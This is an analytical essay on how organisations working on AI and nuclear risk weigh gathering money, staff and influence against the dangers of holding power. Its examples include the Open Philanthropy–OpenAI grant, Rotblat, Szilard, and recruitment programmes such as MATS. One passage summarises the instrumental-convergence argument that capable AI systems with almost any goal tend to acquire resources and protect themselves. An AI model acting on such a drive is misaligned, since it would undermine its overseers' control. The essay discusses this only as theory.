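# Building capacity and avoiding power: how risk-reducing organisations weigh the two

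## What is the trade-off between building capacity and avoiding power?

People who try to reduce very large risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or the loss of control over advanced AI, need money, skilled staff and the attention of decision-makers. These resources also give them power over other people. A group that refuses the resources may get nothing done, but one that gathers them may alarm outsiders, misuse the resources, or end up deciding matters nobody asked it to decide. The trade-off is over how much to gather and of what kind.

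Grantmakers face this trade-off when they choose who gets to work on a risk. So do research institutes, campaign groups, and AI developers whose founders gave safety as their reason for starting. Individuals face it too, since an able engineer strengthens whichever company she joins. Most of the recent writing on it comes from people worried about AI, many of them in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. But physicists had already faced the problem in the 1940s, over the atomic bomb.

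### Capacity, influence and power

Capacity means the people, money, skill and organisation that let a group do its work. Capacity-building increases a field's supply of these, for instance by training researchers or founding an institute. Direct work, such as running an experiment or drafting a treaty, deals with the risk itself. Influence is the ability to change what other people decide while leaving them free to refuse, as an adviser does. Power is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others resist. A funder that can close an organisation by not renewing its grant has power over it, even if the two are on good terms.

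A single grant can involve capacity, influence and power at once. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years, from that American grantmaker to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. The money gave OpenAI capacity. It also gave Open Philanthropy influence, since Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems and for good basic research. The grant brought power as well, because Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, took on oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work. About a year later, OpenAI listed him as one of four directors. A director with one vote in four cannot decide anything alone, but management cannot disregard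 his vote as it could his advice.

Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it based its case for the grant on the partnership. In the same month, it recommended $1,995,425, about a fifteenth as much, for an Oxford institute that studied catastrophic risks (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017).

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must also have been getting something else from the grant, most obviously the public backing of a funder that cared about safety. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His account of the motives is a guess, but the effect is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy itself hoped that closeness to a leading laboratory would lend legitimacy to safety work, and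 that closeness could also lend legitimacy to the laboratory.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Two writers on AI gave the standard argument for why so many different agents seek the same things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable AI system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help with nearly everything. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this to the claim that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, which he called instrumental convergence. For example, more computers would help both a machine built to prove theorems and one built to cure malaria.

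This argument applies to any organisation as well as to machines. Let F(R) be the set of things an organisation can do with resources R. With a larger amount, R′, it can still do everything it could do before by leaving the extra unspent, so F(R) is contained in F(R′). The best option in F(R′) is therefore at least as good as the best option in F(R), by the organisation's own standard. We can conclude this without knowing the organisation's goal or what will happen in the future.

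Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly about its grant to OpenAI. It found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would let it respond to a wide variety of situations in a way that funding any single line of research would not. It added that much of its other AI work aimed to build a field that could also respond to a wide variety of situations.

However, the proof relies on assumptions that organisations break. It assumes that nobody reacts to the gain, but rivals, journalists and governments do, and some people think this backlash is a serious drawback. It also assumes that the goal stays fixed while the resources grow, but the people in an organisation may come to want something other than its founding purpose (mission drift). Finally, accepting the wrong donation can reduce what an organisation can do. Pugwash, a long-running series of conferences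 on nuclear weapons and other dangers, works as a neutral platform for dialogue, so in its charter of April 2026 it undertakes to accept money only in ways that protect its independence (Pugwash, 2026).

Using R for both capacity and power in the proof obscures another difference between them. Every group in a field can become more skilled at once, but they cannot all have the deciding vote on the same question. An argument for why holding that vote is useful does not yet cover the effects on the people who lose it.

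### Why structural power-seeking leaves motive out

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, uses the term "structural power-seeking" for acting in ways that tend to increase one's power, regardless of motive or character. Examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence inside governments, and favouring job candidates who share one's worries.

Ngo leaves motive out largely because outsiders cannot see it. An ambitious person and a selfless one who both accept the argument about resources will do much the same things, so their conduct reveals little about their motives. In the case of the OpenAI grant, for example, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Even if everyone acted in good faith, an outsider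 can see the board seat but has no way to separate judgement from friendship. Motives also change, and when people leave, others take over their positions.

The drawback of this definition is that it covers nearly everybody. Ngo accepts that no group gets anything done without some structural power-seeking, so the interesting questions are about degree. The definition also doesn't distinguish a person who means to hand power back from one who means to keep it. That difference matters a good deal for what happens next, even if nobody can verify it in advance.

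Ngo had earlier tried to distinguish capability from power in *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022). He urged effective altruists to become the adults in the room, responsible and capable enough to steer humanity towards good outcomes, and said this was different from being in charge or having a lot of power. The distinction is real, since plenty of competent people hold no office, but it is hard to see how anyone could steer humanity through competence alone.

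### Two outlooks

In *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, Lizka Vaintrob (2025) described two loose clusters of attitudes that she felt pulling her in opposite directions. She posted the notes that June and called them very rough, but they are useful because she presents both sides with some sympathy.

One view is that getting things done should come first, because the world has urgent problems and some of the people in charge are dangerously irresponsible. On this view, anyone who pretends to be helpless, or gives up power to avoid doing anything wrong, is shirking. People should be willing to do slightly ugly work, such as networking, making their research punchier than it needs to be, advertising it on social media, toning down their odd habits, and sometimes excluding a person who is earnestly trying their best. Some choices can't wait, and trying to keep every option open can backfire.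 Vaintrob adds that we should check our reasoning when the nicest course of action also turns out to be the most effective.

The other outlook emphasises humility. Power corrupts, and we overestimate how well we and our allies would use it. We also forget how evil it would probably be to reshape the world as we think best. Any one group plays a small part in a collective project. Decisions shared among many different people are less fragile than decisions made by a few, and they leave room to try more things. This outlook also favours honesty, openness to criticism and not treating every dispute as zero-sum, because these norms still work when everyone follows them. Shading the truth when your cause is important enough doesn't work as a general norm, because nearly every cause looks important enough to its supporters.

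Vaintrob had been moving towards humility, mostly for reasons she draws from experience. She had watched people seek influence for altruistic ends and then not use it as they had said they would, or often not use it at all. Several times she had felt uneasy about a small lapse, such as sloppy communication of research, and scolded herself for pedantry. She later decided that the unease had been right, because the work did mislead people or the person went on to do worse. She had come to think that habit and local incentives drive people more than reasoned choice does. She also felt more strongly that nobody alive is wise, and so worried more about lock-in, meaning arrangements that later people cannot undo.

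Her theoretical argument is that decision-makers make mistakes, especially when nobody checks them, and that bargaining tends to produce better decisions. She adds that future people have no power today, and that a generation that claims too much power for itself takes away their chance to experiment.

Vaintrob's evidence is testimony. She names no cases, gives no counts, and herself warns of confirmation bias. The remark about unspent influence still seems important to me, because the case for gathering power first depends on somebody using it well later.

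[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The remark about unspent influence is an important one all the same, because the case for gathering power first depends on somebody using it well later."]

In a footnote, Vaintrob applies the argument about resources to altruists. Someone who wants money for comfort soon has enough, but the value of each extra dollar hardly falls for someone who wants to help as many people as possible, because they can always use more. She worries that ideological and altruistic people may therefore be the most likely to try hard to gain power.

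She still accepts much of the outlook she is leaving. She writes that humanity has great power over the future and cannot simply give it up, and that by default this generation may hand it on thoughtlessly. She expects a deliberate attempt to go better, though she allows that it might not. She tentatively guesses that working out a responsible hand-over could be the most important task for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. She also does not think that respecting other people's freedom means yielding to future Stalins.

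### Rotblat and Szilard

Vaintrob's notes also point to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who gave up his place on the atomic bomb project. Rotblat, a Pole working in Britain, joined the project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, gives his reasons for leaving. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier that portrayed him as a spy. Rotblat showed it was worthless, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

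Holdren's obituary in *Science*, *Retrospective*, describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Some details are less certain because they rest on his memory after forty years. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start, which fits the dinner story, but the historian Barton Bernstein has questioned Rotblat's recollection. Rotblat also wrote that a box with all his documents vanished on the train to New York, yet the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of his papers from Los Alamos.

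When Rotblat left the bomb project, he lost whatever say he had over the bomb. He had to keep quiet, so his example could not sway his colleagues, and the work went on without him. He gained control over his own research, which he turned to medicine, and the freedom to campaign after the war. He did not rule out repeating the mistake, writing that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

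He went on to help found Pugwash, which first met in July 1957. Its participants meet in private and as individuals, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences*, their ideas reach policymakers quickly because of their standing at home. This gives Pugwash influence with very little formal power. Pugwash still needed money, though, and there was a struggle over control. Zaidi (2023), in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, shows that the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid in full for the first three meetings and wanted to include people from outside science. The scientists who led Pugwash eased him out and wrote an official history that reduced his part to funding and logistics.

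Historians credit the Pugwash conferences with some part in nuclear arms control, and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. But Barnaby, in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, thought Pugwash had begun to fade without achieving its goal of complete nuclear disarmament.

Leo Szilard, by contrast, sought political power. He had helped start the American bomb project in 1939, and by 1961 he feared that the arms race was leading to war. *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World* (Lanouette and Grufman, 2012) describes how he concluded that clever ideas for arms control were not enough without the power to back them. He proposed a lobby that would send scientists to Washington to reason with officials and senators, and would direct campaign money to candidates who favoured arms control. Szilard wrote in a memorandum to possible supporters that, without votes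 or contributions, these distinguished scientists "would be heard, but they might not be listened to".

He had calculated that 20,000 people earning an average of $10,000, each giving 1 or 2 per cent of their income, would provide $2 million to $4 million a year. The money would have the most effect in campaigns for the Senate, which must consent to treaties. Every state has two senators whatever its population, campaigns in sparsely populated western states were cheap, and senators serve six-year terms.

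Szilard had thought 25,000 pledges necessary, but by late February 1962 he had about 400. In a letter of 28 February, Szilard (1962) estimated that waiting passively would bring between 1,000 and 2,000. The Council for a Livable World started work that June anyway. In the autumn elections it passed on over $20,000 to George McGovern, who won his Senate seat in South Dakota by a few hundred votes, and over $10,000 and over $4,000 to two other candidates, who also won. These figures come from Szilard's own appeal for supporters, and McGovern's margin was so thin that almost anything could have decided his race. Lanouette and Grufman write that Szilard had first hoped for $25 million, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, because even 25,000 pledges of 2 per cent of income would have yielded about $5 million a year at the incomes he assumed.

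Szilard gained influence over politicians that argument alone had not given him, but he gave up the neutrality that Pugwash protected, because the Council had to take sides in elections and keep its donors. He does not seem to have minded. When the large donations did not arrive, he joked that threatening to withhold a donation from a congressman works just as well as promising one.

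## Why do people who want to reduce large risks build capacity first?

Szilard thought he needed 25,000 pledges, but he started his lobby with a few hundred. Many people who now work on AI risk would have told him to keep recruiting. They think finding and training others is often the best thing an able person can do, because each recruit may do decades of work. They also fear that careless people will make the decisions if careful people hold back.

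### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives the usual version of the argument. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Suppose a researcher can spend a month on her own research or on persuading an equally talented friend to take up the same work for life. If she persuades the friend, she gives up a month of research but almost doubles what she achieves over her career.

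Some notation shows how little persuasion this takes. Let q be the value of a year of the researcher's own direct work and t the time she spends recruiting, so that recruiting costs her qt. Let L be the number of years the friend would work in the field, r the value that each of those years adds, and p the amount by which her effort raises the chance that the friend joins. Recruiting is the better choice when

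p × r × L > q × t.

If the two are equally good, t is one month and L is thirty years, then p only has to exceed 1 in 360. A month of persuasion is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that the friend joins by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

Bergal notes that the argument depends on how good the forgone direct work would have been and how easily one can recruit people of similar talent. If an employer would have filled the friend's job anyway, r in the formula is only the difference between the friend and the next candidate. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks this difference is often large. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes jobs that draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers.

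The friend also gives up their old career. One commenter on Bergal's post asked why somebody who has spent ten years feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that AI is an emergency, and mentioned two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. That reply will satisfy people who already agree that AI is an emergency. For anyone else, r should be the value of the new career minus the value of the old one, so it could be negative.

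Bergal admits she has no rigorous way to estimate the value of the direct work that people forgo to build capacity. She thinks many of the people whom the larger safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would hire next could achieve more by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. In 2021 she split her time equally between grants for technical safety research and grants for capacity-building. She later moved entirely to capacity-building because it seemed several times as valuable, maybe ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical research look considerably better than they did then.

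Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical safety group Redwood Research, gave her a more guarded answer. He didn't know how many of those hires could do what she described, but thought anyone who could should strongly consider it. He compared Redwood with MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He saw them as different philosophies for getting more safety research done, and found it very unclear which was better. But he thought any rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong.

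Some evidence suggests that more people want to do direct work than capacity-building. According to 80,000 Hours, two capacity-building organisations estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire somebody to help run it. That comparison is a little unfair, because a fellowship is a short, paid opportunity to learn, while the other opening was an operations job. If so many people want to do research, one more applicant adds less to it, and the researcher in the example gives up less by recruiting. People also have a selfish reason to prefer research. 80,000 Hours concedes that fieldbuilding, its word for capacity-building, leads to fewer opportunities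 outside AI safety, and that moving from direct work into fieldbuilding is easier than moving back.

Direct work also recruits people, so the choice is less stark than the formula suggests. An academic trains students, and an influential bill can introduce politicians to a problem they had never considered. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but he would like more of it to come from people who also do the research. MATS began as a side project of full-time students at Stanford.

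### The argument from responsibility

The other argument is that when careful people turn down influence, it goes to somebody else, who may care less about the risk. MATS made this argument in 2023 in reply to critics who thought it was growing the field too fast. It expected new organisations and funders to enter AI safety as public interest rose, and thought it important to place competent safety researchers in them early. Open Philanthropy had a similar reason for wanting a seat on OpenAI's board. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, told Bergal that a work of Harry Potter fan fiction had introduced him to "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person is responsible for how things turn out even when the job officially belongs to someone else.

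A careful person who takes a post adds the difference between her decisions and those of whoever would have held it instead. This difference can be large, but only if the post comes with the power to make important decisions. If Rotblat had stayed at Los Alamos, he would have had no say in where the bomb was dropped, however careful he was.

The argument also depends on the post existing whether or not the careful person takes it. A vacant board seat at an established company meets this condition, but a new company would not exist without its founders. Someone who starts an AI company to keep the technology in good hands also adds a competitor to the race, and has to count that against the plan. The argument also depends on the careful person remaining careful, and the later conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic casts some doubt on that.

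People who accept this argument feel they have to keep growing. 80,000 Hours says that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in money and staff, and that AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars. A safety field that stays the same size therefore has a shrinking share of the people who understand the technology.

### Evidence that recruitment works

Coefficient Giving has backed these arguments with a lot of money. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. By comparison, the OpenAI grant, which had looked large in 2017, came to $10 million a year. The team's grantees include MATS, 80,000 Hours, university student groups, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

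Bergal's main evidence that this works comes from a survey her team ran in 2023, after a similar one in 2020. The respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their career path, which could be anything, including "my partner".

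Of the 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common answer was university groups, with 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%) and the main series of effective altruism conferences with 38 (12%). Almost as many, 37 (11%), named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was early to write about AI risk and very pessimistic about it. Only 6 people named MATS, which was then very new.

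Bergal acknowledges flaws in this sample. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when people usually came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas more people now encounter the subject directly.

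A larger problem is that the survey reached only people who had joined the field or seemed about to. It missed anyone who went to a student group for a term, disliked it and chose another career. The results therefore can't show what share of the people a programme reaches will change course, which is p in the formula. Even an important influence may not have been decisive, since many respondents might have entered the field some other way.

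Bergal also collected accounts from nine people whose work she thinks is valuable. She says she chose them herself, and two of them now work at Coefficient Giving. Some describe a change of direction. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours had persuaded him to stop looking for certainty and try the work, and had connected him with people who did it. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and says it would not exist without MATS.

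Others say they were already heading towards this work and were helped to get there sooner. Catherine Brewer, one of the two at Coefficient Giving, guessed that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months earlier, though this led to a useful summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, a colleague who endorsed Bergal's post, thought he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, only more slowly. If recruiting brings a career forward by six months instead of creating thirty years of work, L falls by a factor of sixty, and the month of persuasion has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points instead of 0.3.

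80,000 Hours offers another estimate. BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If its courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has in effect produced nearly 100 careers with a staff of seven. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the multiplier would be very small, with about ten careers in total, or between one and two per staff member.

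The number of alumni is also odd, because 80,000 Hours itself counted just over a thousand full-time workers in the whole field in 2025, and nearly all of them would have to have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field has grown a lot since, or the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety job. Several programmes can also claim the same person. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, went through a Harvard student group, a retreat and MATS, and each could reasonably count him as a success.

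The growth of the field is easier to establish than its causes. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on AI risk rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. That is an increase of about 3,000%, or a doubling roughly every 19 months. 80,000 Hours attributes some of this to the arrival of powerful language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. It is not an independent source, because it relies on Bergal's survey, she commented on drafts of its article, and her team funds it.

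### When to stop building

Recruits only help if they eventually do some direct work, so anyone who accepts the multiplier argument has to decide when to stop building capacity. A simple model illustrates what that decision depends on, though its numbers are invented and are not a forecast.

A group starts with one unit of capacity. In any year it can build, in which case its capacity grows at a continuous rate g, or it can do direct work, in which case it produces one unit of work for each unit of capacity and its capacity stays the same. The work is useful only before a deadline T years away, for instance the arrival of a dangerous technology. If the group builds for s years and then works until the deadline, its total output is

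W(s) = e^(gs) × (T − s).

Building for longer makes the group larger for the remaining time, but leaves less of that time. The derivative of W is e^(gs) × (g(T − s) − 1), which is zero when T − s = 1/g. The group should therefore stop building 1/g years before the deadline. If less time than that remains at the start, it should not build at all.

With g = 0.5 and T = 6, the best plan is to build for four years and work for two. The group's capacity grows to e², or about 7.4 units, and the group produces about 14.8 units of work. Working directly for all six years would have produced 6. With T = 2, any time spent building reduces the total, so the group should start work at once.

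A group that builds for four years is betting heavily on the date, as its output under different deadlines makes clear.

| Actual deadline | Build for four years, then work | Direct work throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0 | 4 |
| 5 years | 7.4 | 5 |
| 6 years | 14.8 | 6 |
| 8 years | 29.6 | 8 |

The plan does better than direct work if the deadline is more than about 4.6 years away. If the deadline is four years away, the group will have recruited many people by then, but they will have done no direct work.

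The field's actual growth rate of 0.43 is close to the invented 0.5, but g should include only the growth that building causes. Suppose that half of the 0.43 comes from general interest in AI and would continue even if everybody did direct work. With six years to go, the best plan still starts with building and produces about 15.3 units, against 12.2 for direct work throughout. That is about a quarter more, whereas at g = 0.5 with no outside growth, building first more than doubled the output.

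Nobody knows the date of the deadline, of course. Suppose instead that it arrives at random with a constant yearly hazard h, so that the danger in any year is the same however many years have already passed. A group that builds for s years has a chance of e^(−hs) of getting to use its capacity. If it does, it has e^(gs) units and can expect 1/h more years in which to work. Its expected output is

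W(s) = e^((g − h)s) / h.

The group should never build if h is greater than g. If g is greater than h, W rises with every additional year of building, so a group trying to maximise W would build forever and never do any direct work. With g = 0.5 and h = 0.2, for example, each additional year of building raises expected output by about 35%.

Waiting never brings the expected deadline any closer, so the group has as good a reason to postpone this year as it had last year. At h = 0.2 it can expect five more years today, and if the deadline hasn't arrived after ten years, it can still expect five more. Meanwhile the chance that it ever uses its capacity shrinks, to about 14% if it builds for ten years and 2% if it builds for twenty. Expected output keeps rising only because the group would be enormous in the few cases where the deadline came late. This can happen without anyone in the group being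 lazy or dishonest. Vaintrob's observation that people who sought influence for altruistic ends often never used it fits this pattern, although she doesn't explain it this way.

In practice growth slows down. If the field kept growing at its 2017 to 2025 rate, it would have over 30,000 people by 2033 and about a million by 2041. At some point suitable recruits run short, g drops below h, and direct work becomes the better choice under the model. But a group can always persuade itself that this point is still a few years off, especially when its staff are good at recruiting and enjoy it. For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders, which trains some of its fellows to build more capacity. That may well be sensible, but each such layer further delays the direct work that the money is meant to support.

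The model also treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten years. This is wrong for research in which each step depends on the last and for work on a law that a parliament will vote on this year, so neither can wait until the field is larger.

However, the model leaves out an argument for building now. One of Bergal's commenters expects donors from Anthropic to bring much more money into AI safety very soon. The field would then be short of good people and projects to fund, which take time to develop. 80,000 Hours thinks a surge of donations after Anthropic goes public is plausible but far from guaranteed. Such a surge would also tie much of the field's income to the fortunes of one AI company.

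### Will newcomers arrive too late?

Another commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028. They thought that perhaps half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with the research ability of the best AI systems, and said they would already put less effort into recruiting beginners.

Bergal also answered a more general question, whether having little time left should favour direct work. She said that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building looks good even if very little time remains. She accepted that the worry has some force for programmes aimed at high-school students. Max Nadeau's story supports her. He went to California for a retreat he expected to last three days, stayed six weeks as a teaching assistant on a machine learning course,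 and went on to an internship at Redwood. But Hobbhahn received a book about the dangers of AI in his first week at university in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. If seven years is at all typical of people who go on to found organisations, Bergal's best examples took longer than the time the commenter thinks is left.

A third commenter argued that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation and what they could do about it, and very little through their research. The sceptic answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, and that an AI system may soon be able to supervise other AI systems. But the sceptic agreed that these points apply much less to policy and communications. So even if the sceptic is right about research, the lesson is to recruit different people, such as experienced professionals who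 already know how a ministry or a newsroom works. Bergal's list of projects she would like to fund includes programmes for mid-career professionals and workshops for policymakers and journalists.

### Do recruits end up speeding the danger?

The argument so far leaves out recruits who don't do the work their recruiters had in mind. A person who learns machine learning to make AI safe can take the same skills into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful and may bring the danger closer.

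MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS reports that it has 527 alumni and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. It gives no figure for capabilities research, but even if the remaining 20% all did such work, those in safety or security would outnumber them four to one.

Bergal's commenters give more favourable ratios, but they disagree with each other. One cited an earlier MATS analysis in which 49% of alumni had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently and 1.4% worked on capabilities. That comes to about 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers, some of whom may have been between jobs. Another commenter, who spoke of "our alumni" and so presumably works at MATS, put the ratio at 8 to 1, using career data over a longer period.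 This matches the 80% figure if half of the remaining 20% worked on capabilities.

At a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good.

People at MATS think d is much smaller than that. In 2023, MATS valued one more typical safety researcher as highly as 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, arguing that most capabilities researchers work on pointless things such as image generation and that safety research has more easy discoveries left. The commenter with the 8 to 1 ratio now puts the figure closer to 100, but does not think 10 would be unreasonable. On that view, d is a hundredth of b and the programme would not do net harm. But both figures are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and they differ by a factor of ten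 or more.

Another defence uses a hypothetical field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme meant to produce safety researchers sends 500 people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers still improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This is reassuring only if the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends on how soon very powerful systems arrive, 500 more people building them increases it, and the 500 new safety researchers have to make up for that.

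The break-even point also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In an earlier call for applications, MATS named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the employers of its alumni in safety and security. A commenter on Bergal's post worried that methods for making today's AI systems behave reliably may mostly speed up progress, without helping to control much more capable systems later. If this is true of a quarter of the alumni counted as safety researchers, six of every nine people would be reducing the danger and three increasing it, and the break-even point would fall from eight to two.

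The ratio also describes only where alumni went, and what matters is how MATS changed that. MATS pointed out in 2023 that its typical scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have worked in AI anyway. It also paid much less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk, partly to put off people who only wanted a career in AI. If so, MATS deserves little blame for the alumni who work on capabilities. But by the same reasoning it deserves less credit for the others, since most of its applicants already came from AI safety and effective altruism circles.

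MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 cannot settle this. It drew 123 replies, and an unsigned analysis for MATS warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that what they credit to the programme is only their own opinion.

Rapid growth could do harm in other ways. In 2023, MATS took seriously the criticism that too many naive or deferential newcomers would lower the quality of thinking in the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says he doesn't really understand this concern, because funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. High standards would protect the research, but they would do less to stop a newcomer from explaining the subject badly to a large audience or putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, two of the harms that Bergal lists. She also mentions empowering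 people who make things worse, and counts among the substantial negatives the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to effective altruist causes who went to prison for fraud. Her best guess is still that the work of groups concerned with catastrophic risks has been very good on the whole.

### Did capacity-building create the frontier developers?

The break-even rule is about typical researchers, but the most serious accusation against capacity-building concerns a few very atypical people. One of Bergal's commenters argued that efforts to get people to work on the risk of human extinction led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI systems). The commenter wrote that if these companies count, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good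 so far, although it isn't clear that they should.

One reason 80,000 Hours gives for recruiting is that talent is "heavy-tailed", meaning the best people achieve far more than their peers. The same is true of people who do harm. If one recruit in a thousand founds a company that brings dangerous AI several years closer, the other recruits may not make up for it, even if the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones by 8 to 1.

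Bergal disagreed, saying that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She doubts that the companies sped up AI enough to lose the world much useful time. She thinks the world would be worse off without the movement, because people would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare.

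Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made a similar point about counting harms and benefits equally broadly, but he was less confident about the result. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that capacity-building had done net harm. As benefits, he pointed to a long public record of altruistic concern about AI and to the people all over the world who now draw on the movement's ideas when working out what to do. He thought these might outweigh the damage from the acceleration.

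Bergal and Habryka are right that good and bad effects have to be judged by the same standard. But Bergal compares a world with both the movement and the companies to a world with neither, and a critic may want to consider a third, in which the movement spread its warnings and nobody in it started an AI company. It is hard to say whether that was possible, because the same conviction that AI would be enormously important drove both the warnings and the companies, and no one controlled what people did once they held it. Habryka does think people can tell the good from the bad in advance, largely by looking at what recruits will have an incentive to do, and that some capacity-building undermines the rest.

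Bergal's case for the future is easier to accept than her verdict on the past. AI now attracts so much money and talent from people with no interest in catastrophic risk that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up, but they can still make a visible difference to the field of a thousand or so people working on that risk. This also weakens the argument from responsibility, because a careful person who joins a large AI company today is much less likely to change its course than one who joined at the start.

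## Does seeking influence provoke resistance that cancels the gain?

When a movement gains money, staff and allies in government, some of the people who notice will organise against it. The multiplier argument for recruiting doesn't account for this resistance. If it is strong enough, a movement could grow for years and end up with no more influence than it started with.

### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo raised this worry with his colleagues in July 2024. His *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* begins by claiming that people in AI safety seek power, in his structural sense, more than most other advocacy groups do. As examples, he says they raise money, gain influence in government, and try to shape the values of AI systems, stop the release of some research and models, and recruit students as early as high school.

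Ngo offers several reasons for the difference. People in AI safety tend to judge actions by their consequences, and working backwards from a desired outcome soon leads to the goal of gaining power. They feel unusual urgency and responsibility, and many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also focus on elites who share their motives, partly because the field is young and its risks are abstract. He thinks these traits are often appropriate.

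People resist those who gain power. Outsiders can't check motives, and they know that people often invent arguments after the fact for whatever benefits them, so they are wise to ask who will end up with more power. For example, the reasons for licensing AI developers may be good, but licensing would also give safety experts a say over which models a company may release, and opponents will notice that first.

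Ngo thought that seeking influence was already provoking resistance. Critics had attacked the decision to keep some models private, the role of billionaire donors, and the assumption that safety researchers know whose values an AI system should have. Some journalists wrote about AI safety as if it were a conspiracy. An "accelerationist" movement had also formed, which wanted faster progress and defended open-source AI (models that anyone can download and change). Ngo didn't want his colleagues to avoid such resistance at all costs. He thought people overestimate the harm of bad publicity and often lose more by avoiding it than they would have lost from the publicity itself. But reputational damage accumulates, and people find it harder to work out what is true once they think in terms of "us" and "them".

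He expected the struggle for control over AI to grow. People who took advanced AI seriously early on could gain influence easily because few others thought control over it was worth fighting for. As AI becomes more important, their early efforts will bring greater benefits, but people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will also compete for control. A strategy that depends on power could then succeed or fail on a much larger scale.

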